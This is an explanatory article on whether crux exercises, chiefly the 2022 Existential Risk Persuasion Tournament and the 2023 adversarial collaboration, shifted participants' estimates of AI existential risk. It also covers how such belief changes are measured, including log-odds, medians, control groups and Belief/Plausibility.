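# Have Structured Crux Exercises Changed Beliefs About AI Risk?

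## What a crux exercise is and how a change of belief is measured

A crux exercise is a structured attempt to find out why people disagree and, if possible, to reduce the disagreement. Participants identify the specific claims their disagreement depends on (the cruxes), then debate them, forecast them or gather evidence on them. Over the past few years, researchers have tried this on the question of whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Informed people's probability estimates for this differ by a factor of hundreds.

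In the two exercises with the best measurements, opposed groups argued for weeks or months and ended nearly as far apart as they began. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that rewarded participants for sharing good arguments. After four months of discussion, neither side had materially shifted the other. A smaller group tried again for eight weeks in spring 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median (middle) estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the participants most worried about AI and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the doubters.

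How much change that amounts to is less obvious than it looks, and most of what follows concerns the measuring.

### The claim in dispute

The claim is that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, usually by 2100. The 2023 project defined this as either human extinction or a collapse of civilization with no recovery. Rosenberg and colleagues defined collapse as world output below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or a population below one million. Either condition had to start before 2100 and last at least a million years without a break. This definition is very demanding, since it would exclude a disaster that killed half of humanity and was followed by a slow recovery over several centuries.

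Other exercises worded their questions differently. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), the tournament's lead author explained that it asked separately about extinction and about the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience of a Harvard book talk about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and told people to assume that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Someone could consistently answer 2% to the 2023 question and 30% to the Harvard one. The level of an estimate in one exercise is therefore a poor guide to the level in another, and only changes within an exercise, on fixed wording, are worth comparing.

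The 2023 project called its two sides the concerned group and the skeptic group. The concerned group tended to reason from the precedent that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Many of them still considered their own low estimates of the risk worryingly high.

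### Cruxes, double cruxes and adversarial collaborations

A belief is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, gives the example of two parents who disagree about whether their middle school should require uniforms. One parent wants uniforms because she thinks they make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. If she learned that uniforms had no such effect, she would stop supporting them, so this belief is a crux for her. She may also think that uniforms look smart, but persuading her otherwise wouldn't change her position because her support doesn't depend on it.

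Suppose the second parent opposes uniforms and doubts that they reduce class distinctions, but would change his mind if he learned that they did. The claim that uniforms reduce class distinctions is then a crux for both parents, which makes it a double crux. In CFAR's notation, the main claim is A and the double crux is B. The parents disagree about A and B, but both accept "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A". Ideally, B is more concrete than A and easier to check. If B is still too vague, the parents can look for a double crux for B, called C, and repeat the process as needed.

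CFAR's handbook turns this into a procedure. The parties define their terms and pick a specific test case. They list their own cruxes independently, compare lists, and look for shared cruxes together. Then they imagine the double crux settled each way and check whether they would change their minds. This last step guards against a common failure, in which someone names a respectable reason for a belief, loses the argument about that reason, and keeps the belief anyway.

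CFAR counts finding B as progress even before anybody has settled B, because the two people now agree about which beliefs depend on which. By that standard, a conversation can succeed without changing either person's probabilities, although a before-and-after survey would score it as zero. Both scores are fair, but they measure different things, and the evidence on AI risk mostly concerns changes in probabilities.

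Sabien's *Double Crux*, a version of the method from the CFAR handbook labeled "Preliminary/tentative", lists Aumann's agreement theorem among the underlying ideas. According to the theorem, if two ideally rational people start from the same prior beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Real people are not ideal reasoners and do not share priors, so the theorem is a benchmark and does not predict how any particular argument will turn out. It does explain why people who study disagreement find it odd when careful people continue to disagree.

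The strict definition of a crux doesn't fit everyone. CFAR allows that a person might have something like eight partial reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough to support it, so that no single claim is a crux. Forecasting researchers use a graded version instead, in which a question is a better crux the more its answer would be expected to move someone's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues distinguish cruxes from "red flags", events that would alarm a person greatly but that the person thinks very unlikely. A red flag can score poorly as a crux because its low probability reduces the expected change in the person's estimate.

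An adversarial collaboration adds rules and, usually, data. Say the parents each have allies, and the school district offers to try uniforms for a year. The two camps would agree beforehand on which schools take part, what counts as bullying over clothes, and which results would shift each side's view. Each camp would also have to state the other's case in terms the other accepts as fair. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, trace scientific enthusiasm for such projects back at least to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who argued for them in 2003. They surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects and found that participants rarely gave up their original theory, though many developed a more detailed view of when it holds. Their sample includes nobody from a project that collapsed, so if anything the findings probably overstate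 how well the method works.

Those scholars could run experiments, but the participants in the 2023 project could not test claims about 2100 that way. They had to look for substitutes, mostly questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers ought to shift a reasonable person's view of the longer run. Such questions are a much weaker test than trying uniforms in a few schools for a year, so participants who kept their beliefs were not necessarily being stubborn.

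### The exercises

The exercises differ in size, in who took part and in how much they involved argument. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people predict, ran the 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 tournament participants. Some were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions, and others were domain experts, whom the organizers chose for their knowledge of a risk area. The institute's summary of the 2023 project also mentions AI Conditional Trees, which uses AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities, each the chance of one event given that another has happened.

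Public events provide a different kind of evidence. The post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* covers a Munk Debate, part of a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. Before this one, 67% of the audience agreed that AI research poses an existential threat.

| Exercise | Date | Participants | Format | Beliefs recorded before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
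| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June–October 2022 | 169 superforecasters and domain experts | Staged forecasts and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and persuasion | Yes |
| AI adversarial collaboration | April–May 2023 | 11 skeptics, 11 concerned | Online forum, one-on-one video calls, joint search for cruxes | Yes |
| AI Conditional Trees | Under way by spring 2023 | AI experts | Forecasts of one event given another | Asks how beliefs would change |
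| Munk Debate on AI | June 2023 | Four debaters and an audience | Public debate | Yes, by a two-way vote |
| Harvard book talk | March 2026 | 89 attendees who answered both surveys | Talk, moderated conversation, audience questions | Yes, in seven answer ranges |
| Dialogues between researchers | Various | Usually two people | Conversation or written exchange | Varies |

The median skeptic in the 2023 collaboration spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The Harvard audience spent about one hour.

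### Percentage points and log-odds

Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40% and another puts it at 0.1%. After they talk, either the first person comes down to 30% or the second goes up to 1%. Which change would bring them closer together?

Measured in percentage points, the gap starts at 39.9. If the first person falls to 30%, the gap shrinks by a quarter, to 29.9. If the second rises to 1%, it shrinks by only about 2%, to 39.0, which looks like almost no change.

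Measuring the change in log-odds leads to the opposite conclusion. The log-odds of a claim with probability *p* are the natural logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). 40% becomes −0.41 and 0.1% becomes −6.91, so the pair starts 6.50 apart.

| | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Start: 40% and 0.1% | 39.9 | 6.50 |
| First person falls to 30% | 29.9 (25% smaller) | 6.06 (7% smaller) |
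| Second person rises to 1% | 39.0 (2% smaller) | 4.19 (36% smaller) |

The case for log-odds comes from Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability. The rule multiplies a person's odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying odds is the same as adding to log-odds, so a piece of evidence moves everyone who assigns it the same likelihood ratio an equal distance on the log-odds scale, wherever they started. To go from 0.1% to 1%, the second person needs evidence that is about ten times more probable if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. To drop from 40% to 30%, the first person needs evidence that is only about 1.6 times more probable if catastrophe isn't coming than if it is. By this measure, the second person did far more updating (changing the probability they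 assign to the claim).

Percentage points are also useful because they track how much a precaution is worth. If a precaution would remove the danger entirely, its value is proportional to the probability of the danger. Someone who falls from 40% to 30% should therefore be willing to give up much less for it in absolute terms, whereas a move from 0.1% to 1% adds less than one percentage point. But that second move makes the precaution ten times as valuable to that person, which may be enough for them to start supporting it. Log-odds are better for measuring how much evidence people absorbed, and percentage points are better for measuring how far apart they remain on the size of the danger.

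Log-odds give enormous weight to differences between tiny probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts well when probabilities are very low. In the 2023 project, the lowest forecast in the skeptic group was 0.0000001% at the start and 0.0001% at the end. Those figures differ by only about 0.0001 percentage points, but they are 6.9 apart on the log-odds scale, which is more than the distance between the invented pair above. It is unclear whether a person who writes the first number means something different from a person who writes the second, or whether both simply mean "no". One skeptic's apparent rise in that project came from correcting a typo. A log-odds result that depends on one or two such entries deserves little trust.

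The answer format can also hide a change of belief, whichever scale is used to measure it. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, the lowest being "Under 5%". A listener who went from 0.1% to 1% during the evening, the larger of the two invented changes in log-odds, would have ticked the same box twice. They note that a shift of one range might represent 5 percentage points at the ends and 20 in the middle. A two-way vote like the one at the Munk Debate is even coarser, since someone who goes from 90% sure to 60% sure votes the same way both times.

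### Did people move, and did the exercise move them?

Accounts of these exercises often conflate four questions: whether individuals changed their estimates, whether the groups converged (ended closer together), whether the exercise caused the change, and whether the change lasted. The answers can differ for the same exercise.

To know whether individuals changed their beliefs, a researcher has to survey the same people twice. At Harvard, 129 people filled in the first survey and 113 the second, but only 89 did both. Kestin and Soares based their main analysis on those 89. Comparing all 129 with all 113 would have confused changes of belief with differences caused by people leaving early or arriving late.

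Group medians are a poor guide to how individual forecasts changed. Over eight weeks in 2023, the skeptics' median rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, but five of the eleven skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, leaving aside the typo. The median depends only on the middle of the group, so moves in opposite directions can cancel out, and moves far from the middle may not register at all. The mean can mislead too, because a few high forecasts dominate it. The skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46% over the same period, as the highest forecast in the group dropped from 3% to 2%. The median rose while the mean fell, which suggests that the group as a whole had no clear direction.

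Changes in belief don't always produce convergence. If alarming news leads both sides to raise their estimates by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same. The gap can shrink even if only one side changes its estimates. It can also grow, which researchers call polarization. For example, a skeptic who hears the concerned case in full for the first time and finds it weaker than expected may reasonably lower their estimate.

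Beliefs can change during an exercise for reasons other than the exercise. The 2023 collaboration ran in April and May of that year, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, when governments and newspapers were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the reaction of policymakers and the public, which they would have noticed without joining the project. The project had no control group of similar people who made the same forecasts on the same dates without the reading and the calls. With one, any change that appeared in both groups could be attributed to the news, and only the difference between them could count as an effect of the argument. Without one, the best available evidence is the participants' own explanations, which are useful, but people are not always good judges of what changed their minds.

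Short events, such as the hour-long one at Harvard, largely avoid this problem because little happens in the world while they run. But people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI threatens human survival may feel some pressure to report a higher number, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Anonymous polling reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. The Harvard study also had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being in the room.

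Whether a change lasts is the hardest thing to find out, because someone has to ask participants again months later. A survey at the end of an evening or a final forecast on the last day of a project can't show this. A later survey would also need a comparison group, because so much AI news now comes out in a few months that it could change people's beliefs by itself.

### What a single probability leaves out

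All of this takes for granted that a person's belief about AI catastrophe is a number between 0 and 1. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, objects that one number mixes up two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.)

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three faces, you would estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But you have evidence of a star on only one of the six faces, so what Lohn calls the Belief is 1/6. Two faces are blank, which leaves four that could have a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance. If you saw the other three faces, the gap would disappear, and the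 estimate, the Belief and the Plausibility would all be equal.

Applied to AI, this gives every forecaster three quantities that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will come (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn computes the probability of catastrophe as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. The 2023 starting medians of skeptics and concerned participants are therefore compatible with both groups having the same Belief in catastrophe (C). A skeptic with C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5 has a probability of 0.1%, while a concerned participant with C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998 has a probability of 25%. The two differ only in how much they think they know against catastrophe.

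If that were the real situation, before-and-after measurements could mislead in both directions. If the concerned participant's certainty of no catastrophe rose from 0.0015 to 0.0020, the probability would fall from 25% to 20% on very little new evidence. That is the same fall as the concerned group's median. If the participant instead learned a great deal and ended at C = 0.1, N = 0.3 and I = 0.6, the probability would still be 25%. A survey would record no change, although the participant's ignorance had fallen by more than a third.

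The two groups probably did not have equal Belief. Lohn offers that case as a mathematical possibility, then observes that the arguments each group gave point to different levels of Belief. The result also depends heavily on the formula used to get a probability. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes is another defensible method, and it gives the same skeptic a probability of about 25% and the same concerned participant about 50%. Lohn also acknowledges that the available rules for combining several experts' answers can produce strange and conflicting results, and that forecasters have had much less practice at stating Belief and Plausibility than at stating probabilities.

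The objection still gives some reason not to assume that people whose probabilities stayed the same learned nothing. Lohn suggests a simple remedy, which is to ask people how strong they think the evidence for catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. Kestin and Soares did something similar when they asked the Harvard audience to rate their confidence in their estimates from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.72 to 3.02, but after one evening with a persuasive speaker, it is hard to know whether the rise reflects more evidence or just a stronger impression. Conditional forecasts are another way to measure ignorance. People who admit to knowing very little should expect their estimates to change a lot as they learn more, and participants in the 2023 collaboration had to estimate how much theirs would change.

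## The 2022 forecasting tournament that rewarded persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) covered nuclear war, disease and climate change as well as AI. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied for funding in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, a book with his personal estimates of the main dangers to humanity, and they could find no systematic survey to compare with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists another aim, which was to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other to change their forecasts.

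### Four stages

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams's post for the institute. Hadshar's earlier write-up of the AI results, written with the institute, swaps the two numbers. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's results show 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI, and the rest in other risks.

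In the first stage, everyone forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. For the second, the organizers put superforecasters and experts on separate teams. Each expert team mixed people from all the risk areas, so an AI researcher might work with a nuclear weapons specialist. In the third stage, the organizers merged the superforecaster and expert teams. In the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own once more.

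Because of this order, arguments that changed a superforecaster's estimate in stage two probably came from other superforecasters. The experts could argue with superforecasters directly only from stage three onward, so persuasion between the two groups should appear in those stages. Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the surge of AI news that complicates the 2023 collaboration did not affect the tournament.

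Every participant had to estimate the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. They gave reasons for their forecasts, and Karger estimated that these reasons totaled more than five million words. Each team then combined its members' reasons into a wiki page with the best argument for the team's median forecast, the case for higher and lower forecasts, and the points still in dispute.

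Hadshar finds that the arguments about AI in the wikis were mostly over whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and how it could kill so many people. Forecasters who doubted the timing cited a long record of failed predictions and experts who thought that current methods needed another breakthrough. Others replied that recent progress had often come faster than predicted. The worried forecasters listed engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and control of supply chains as possible means, and some added that a single careless developer would be enough. Skeptics expected armies to fight back and doubted that anyone would hand an AI control of nuclear weapons.

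The wording of the questions shaped this argument. The tournament counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction, which several teams thought almost impossible to cause. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that roughly ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. This is a decent reason for a low extinction estimate, but it has no bearing on whether people might survive and permanently lose control to AI, which the tournament did not ask about.

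### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check yet

Forecasting tournaments usually wait for the event and reward whoever came closest, which is impractical for questions about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. For dates after 2030, the 2022 tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts.

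Suppose a forecaster believes that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and she expects the superforecasters to say 0.5% and the experts to say 4%. She enters all three numbers. Her reciprocal score depends on how close the 0.5% and the 4% are to what the two groups say, and her own 5% doesn't affect it.

Rewarding forecasters for predicting other forecasters is meant to encourage accuracy. If the others weigh the evidence carefully, the best way to predict them is to weigh the same evidence carefully yourself. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Reciprocal Scoring* by randomly assigning forecasters to different incentives. Forecasters scored on predicting other forecasters were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that the method works for questions whose answers researchers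 can check. For forecasts spanning several decades, the method could fail in a way that such an experiment wouldn't reveal, because a whole community may share a mistake, and a forecaster who predicts that mistake will score well.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the tournament also paid bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other people's forecasts accurately. This rewarded participants for persuading and understanding their opponents, but they gained nothing directly by being persuaded. They could score well for understanding the other side without changing their own estimates.

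### Where the forecasts ended, and how far they had moved

The groups' final medians on AI were far apart. The table also gives medians for the 20% of each group with the best reciprocal scores.

| AI risk | Superforecasters (88) | Best-scoring superforecasters (16) | AI experts (29 or 30) | Best-scoring AI experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.35% | 0.03% |
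| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.46% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.0003% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio is 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. The 2030 ratio compares very small probabilities, but the pattern suggests that the two groups disagreed partly about how soon the danger could arrive.

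It is harder to say how far the groups moved to reach these numbers. Hadshar reports only final medians, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes the movement in words, saying that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite the money on offer. That statement covers all the topics together, not AI specifically. Karger concedes that the shorter-run questions had too few early forecasts to measure convergence, which he calls a flaw of the project. The blogger Scott Alexander reported that when the institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, most still did not want to change their answers.

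The surveys before and after the tournament show one possible small change in belief. Participants said how they would divide $50 billion among the risks if nobody were yet spending anything on them. Superforecasters gave the largest share to AI before the tournament, but afterward they gave the largest share to nuclear war and the second largest to AI. If they did change their minds, four months of argument moved them slightly away from the side more worried about AI. But not everyone answered the second survey, so the difference may only reflect who answered it. On how to spend an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups still put AI first.

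The institute says that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. On a log-odds scale, the two gaps are nearly the same. Karger's rounded figures for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 are 0.5% among nuclear experts and 0.07% among superforecasters, a log-odds gap of 2.0, compared with 2.1 for AI. Both groups put the chance of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes at about 0.004%. Karger takes this agreement as evidence that the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything, and notes that forecasters can draw on a long historical record of natural disasters.

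We can't use biological risk to judge whether opinions about AI were unusually hard to shift, because the organizers asked about it only once, in the survey after the tournament. They left engineered and natural pathogens out of the main tournament because the funders feared that discussing engineered pathogens would spread dangerous ideas.

### What the two sides disagreed about

The experts and superforecasters disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about the effects it would have. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts' median date for advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. Their forecasts for when an AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers were 12 years apart. But the experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters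 gave a 2% or 3% chance.

The follow-up survey offers a rough test of which of these differences mattered. Participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap widened in percentage points and narrowed only from 2.2 to 1.8 in log-odds, so most of the disagreement remains even when both sides assume AGI arrives by 2070.

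Participants then estimated the risk of extinction assuming a year of economic growth above 15% instead. The medians were 1% and 3%, and the gap was 1.1, half what it had been. Explosive growth therefore looks like a better candidate for a crux than the arrival of AGI. I would call it only a candidate, because just 23 experts answered, and they oddly thought extinction less likely given explosive growth than given AGI.

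### High scorers gave lower estimates

Forecasters who were better at predicting other people's answers tended to see less danger, among both experts and superforecasters. The best-scoring AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts. This counts in favor of the skeptics if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events.

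Hadshar cautions that nobody knows whether people with good reciprocal scores are also accurate over decades, though there is some evidence that they are over short periods. The superforecasters also outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; they were no better at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so predicting their views takes skill but has little to do with AI.

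A similar effect could operate among the experts. An expert whose own estimate is close to the superforecasters' can guess theirs by assuming that they think alike, while one who estimates 20% has to imagine an unfamiliar view. Low estimates would then help produce high scores, regardless of how risky AI actually is. The expert result is also based on only five people.

So far, neither group has been clearly more accurate. Alexander pointed out that the superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024, $35 million, looked too low almost immediately, since GPT-4 seems to have cost about $60 million. But when the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 near-term questions in 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

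### What participants and critics thought went wrong

According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out of the tournament. Losing half the experts would weaken any test of whether experts can persuade superforecasters, and would make any shift in the experts' median hard to interpret.

Those who stayed did not always argue much. One participant wrote that only about a third of the group joined the discussion. Another spent around 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, but replies often took more than a week, and by then the participant no longer remembered the reasoning well. A third doubted that comment threads could carry such complicated arguments and had wanted to set up calls. Some answers were careless. One forecaster apparently predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever be born. A few entries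 like that have little effect on a median, but debating the people who wrote them was probably frustrating. These accounts come from participants who chose to comment online, and they do not all agree. One recalled that the best discussions came in the later stages.

The most useful account is by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others. A commenter quotes it beneath Hadshar's post. McCluskey thought the discussion had drastically diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, yet the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. He also thought 59 questions were far too many. The organizers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

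McCluskey had one clear success, with another forecaster who thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of cause and effect, and the forecaster began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the forecaster had other doubts of the same kind, which they never got to.

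The tournament also had too few people who could have answered such doubts. Hadshar quotes rationales from nine teams, so if the organizers spread the AI experts evenly, each team had about three before dropouts. One team's wiki refers to "the team's AI expert" in the singular. McCluskey saw little sign that either group knew much about AI that he didn't, and wondered whether most of the updating had been "the blind leading the blind".

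The expert sample was also unusual in that about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement, so the disagreement between the two groups may partly reflect their different social circles, as well as differences in subject knowledge and forecasting skill.

Other critics worried that earlier estimates had influenced the forecasts. The background material on AI listed some of these, and by one commenter's count four of the seven were exactly 5%. A participant who put extinction at 22% suspected that others had treated Ord's estimate of 10% as the highest respectable one and had not wanted to exceed it. Such effects can be strong. In the institute's separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds, with different examples, instead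 of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but if they read the background material before their first forecast, that forecast may already reflect some of its influence.

The Unjournal (2024), which publishes evaluations of research, also reviewed the working paper. Its evaluators wanted more statistical measures and more formal inference, which is fair because some of the comparisons involve so few people.

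Researchers can test several of these complaints by changing the exercise. The simplest change is to drop the other topics, recruit people willing to spend the time, and let them talk to each other, roughly as the institute did in the 2023 collaboration. If the participants still fail to converge, low engagement becomes a much less convincing explanation for the tournament's result. A study could also recruit more machine-learning specialists, show the earlier estimates to a random half of the forecasters, or add the control group that the 2023 project lacked.

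The value of reciprocal scoring over long periods will take much longer to establish. The institute plans to compare each forecaster's accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

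## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between skeptics and concerned forecasters

Five months after the tournament closed, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up with a single topic, only 22 people and much more discussion. The main activities ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues designed the follow-up partly to test whether closer engagement, and better advocates for the concerned side, would change the result.

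### Who took part

All eleven skeptics came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The organizers or other forecasters had also noticed their careful reasoning and collaborative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

To recruit the concerned group, the organizers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. They then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew AI well, for instance at the research groups Rethink Priorities and Epoch. They wanted people who would probably put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%, but three of the eleven put it at 10% or lower. Several had good public records on short-run forecasts, so both groups included forecasters.

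This recruitment method makes the result hard to generalize. The skeptics had already taken part in the tournament and finished it with forecasts below 1%, so anyone it had persuaded would not have qualified. The concerned participants, many of whom worked on AI safety, had presumably met most of the standard objections before. People who were undecided or new to the subject might have changed their views much more.

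The recruitment probably didn't create false convergence. People picked for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time, because some of the extremity was chance. But the organizers measured change from a new forecast, which they collected at the start of the project, after choosing the participants.

### Eight weeks of argument

The skeptics prepared by reading *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on how advanced AI could transform the world, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from the AI lab DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The concerned group had no similar preparation on the skeptics' arguments. That is reasonable if the aim was to find out whether the skeptics just hadn't heard the arguments for concern,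 but it made the project a weaker test of whether the concerned participants would change their minds.

The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic used all ten hours, and the median concerned participant used well under half of them.

Participants argued mostly on a private online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these one-hour calls, or a little over three hours of moderated one-on-one conversation per person, and a few other calls took place without a moderator. Participants spent much of the rest of their time reading, writing and forecasting, including making forecasts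 on the most promising of about 250 ideas for cruxes.

In one forum thread, a skeptic with the alias Kim argued that an AI able to do AI research wouldn't necessarily cause explosive progress. Books made it easier to write and print more books, and chips helped engineers design better chips, but neither process ran out of control. Kim added that the world has millions of very clever people and the leading AI companies employ only a few hundred of them, so a shortage of talent can't be holding the companies back.

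Xander, a concerned participant, replied that a shortage of inventors has been the main limit on economic growth throughout history, and that data centers could add digital minds far faster than people can raise a new generation. Xander also argued that AI companies would use many more top researchers if they cost pennies. Kim agreed that money is a limit but pointed out that Google has plenty of it and still chooses not to hire more researchers. Another skeptic, Dean, objected that data centers take a lot of time and resources to build. All three responded to what the others had written, which some tournament participants could not say of their own discussions.

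### What counted as a catastrophe

The project's rules limited the outcome to extinction or a million-year collapse. For AI to count as the cause, more than 80% of a panel of researchers at the funder would have to believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022.

The definition therefore required a specific outcome but allowed AI to be only one of its causes. A war that wiped out humanity could count if AI had helped to start it. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous would not count, nor would a future in which everyone chose to become a digital being.

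The organizers also asked about a less extreme disaster, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned median was 32% and the skeptic median was 1%. Compared with the starting forecasts of existential catastrophe, the gap was wider in percentage points (31 against 24.9) but narrower in log-odds (3.8 against 5.8). The skeptics' forecast was ten times their forecast for existential catastrophe, so part of their doubt was about whether anything could kill nearly everyone. But most of the disagreement remained. One skeptic thought the disagreement shouldn't matter for policy, since a 1% chance and a 25% chance of such a disaster are both "too damn high".

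### How far the two groups moved

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic median | 0.10% | 0.12% | Up 0.02 points |
| Concerned median | 25% | 20% | Down 5 points |
| Gap between medians, percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% smaller |
| Gap between medians, log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% smaller |
| Skeptic mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | Down 0.08 points |
| Concerned mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | Down 4.6 points |

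The concerned side accounted for nearly all of the convergence in percentage points and about 60% of it in log-odds. The skeptics' mean moved away from the concerned group only because one skeptic went from 3% to 2%. The mean of the other ten rose from 0.30% to 0.31%.

The individual forecasts, which Rosenberg and colleagues list in an appendix, show how much each group's median depends on single people. (The concerned group's final forecasts there average 23.4%, not 23.8%, a difference too small to matter.) The same concerned participant had the median forecast at the start and at the end, with five people above and five below both times, so the fall in the median from 25% to 20% is one person's change of mind. The skeptic who ended at the other group's median was one of three who began at 0.1%. The other two finished at 0.2% and 0.02%.

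### Why concerned participants lowered their forecasts

Five of the eleven concerned participants kept their original forecasts of 35%, 30%, 30%, 10% and 9%. The other six all went down.

| Start | End | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | AI might take over without wiping out humanity |
| 60% | 30% | Public attention to AI risk made a slowdown more likely |
| 25% | 20% | Relevant people took the risk more seriously than expected |
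| 22.9% | 17.5% | The record of humans driving related species extinct was less bleak than expected |
| 21% | 18% | The original forecast had not allowed for regulation |
| 4% | 2.4% | None |

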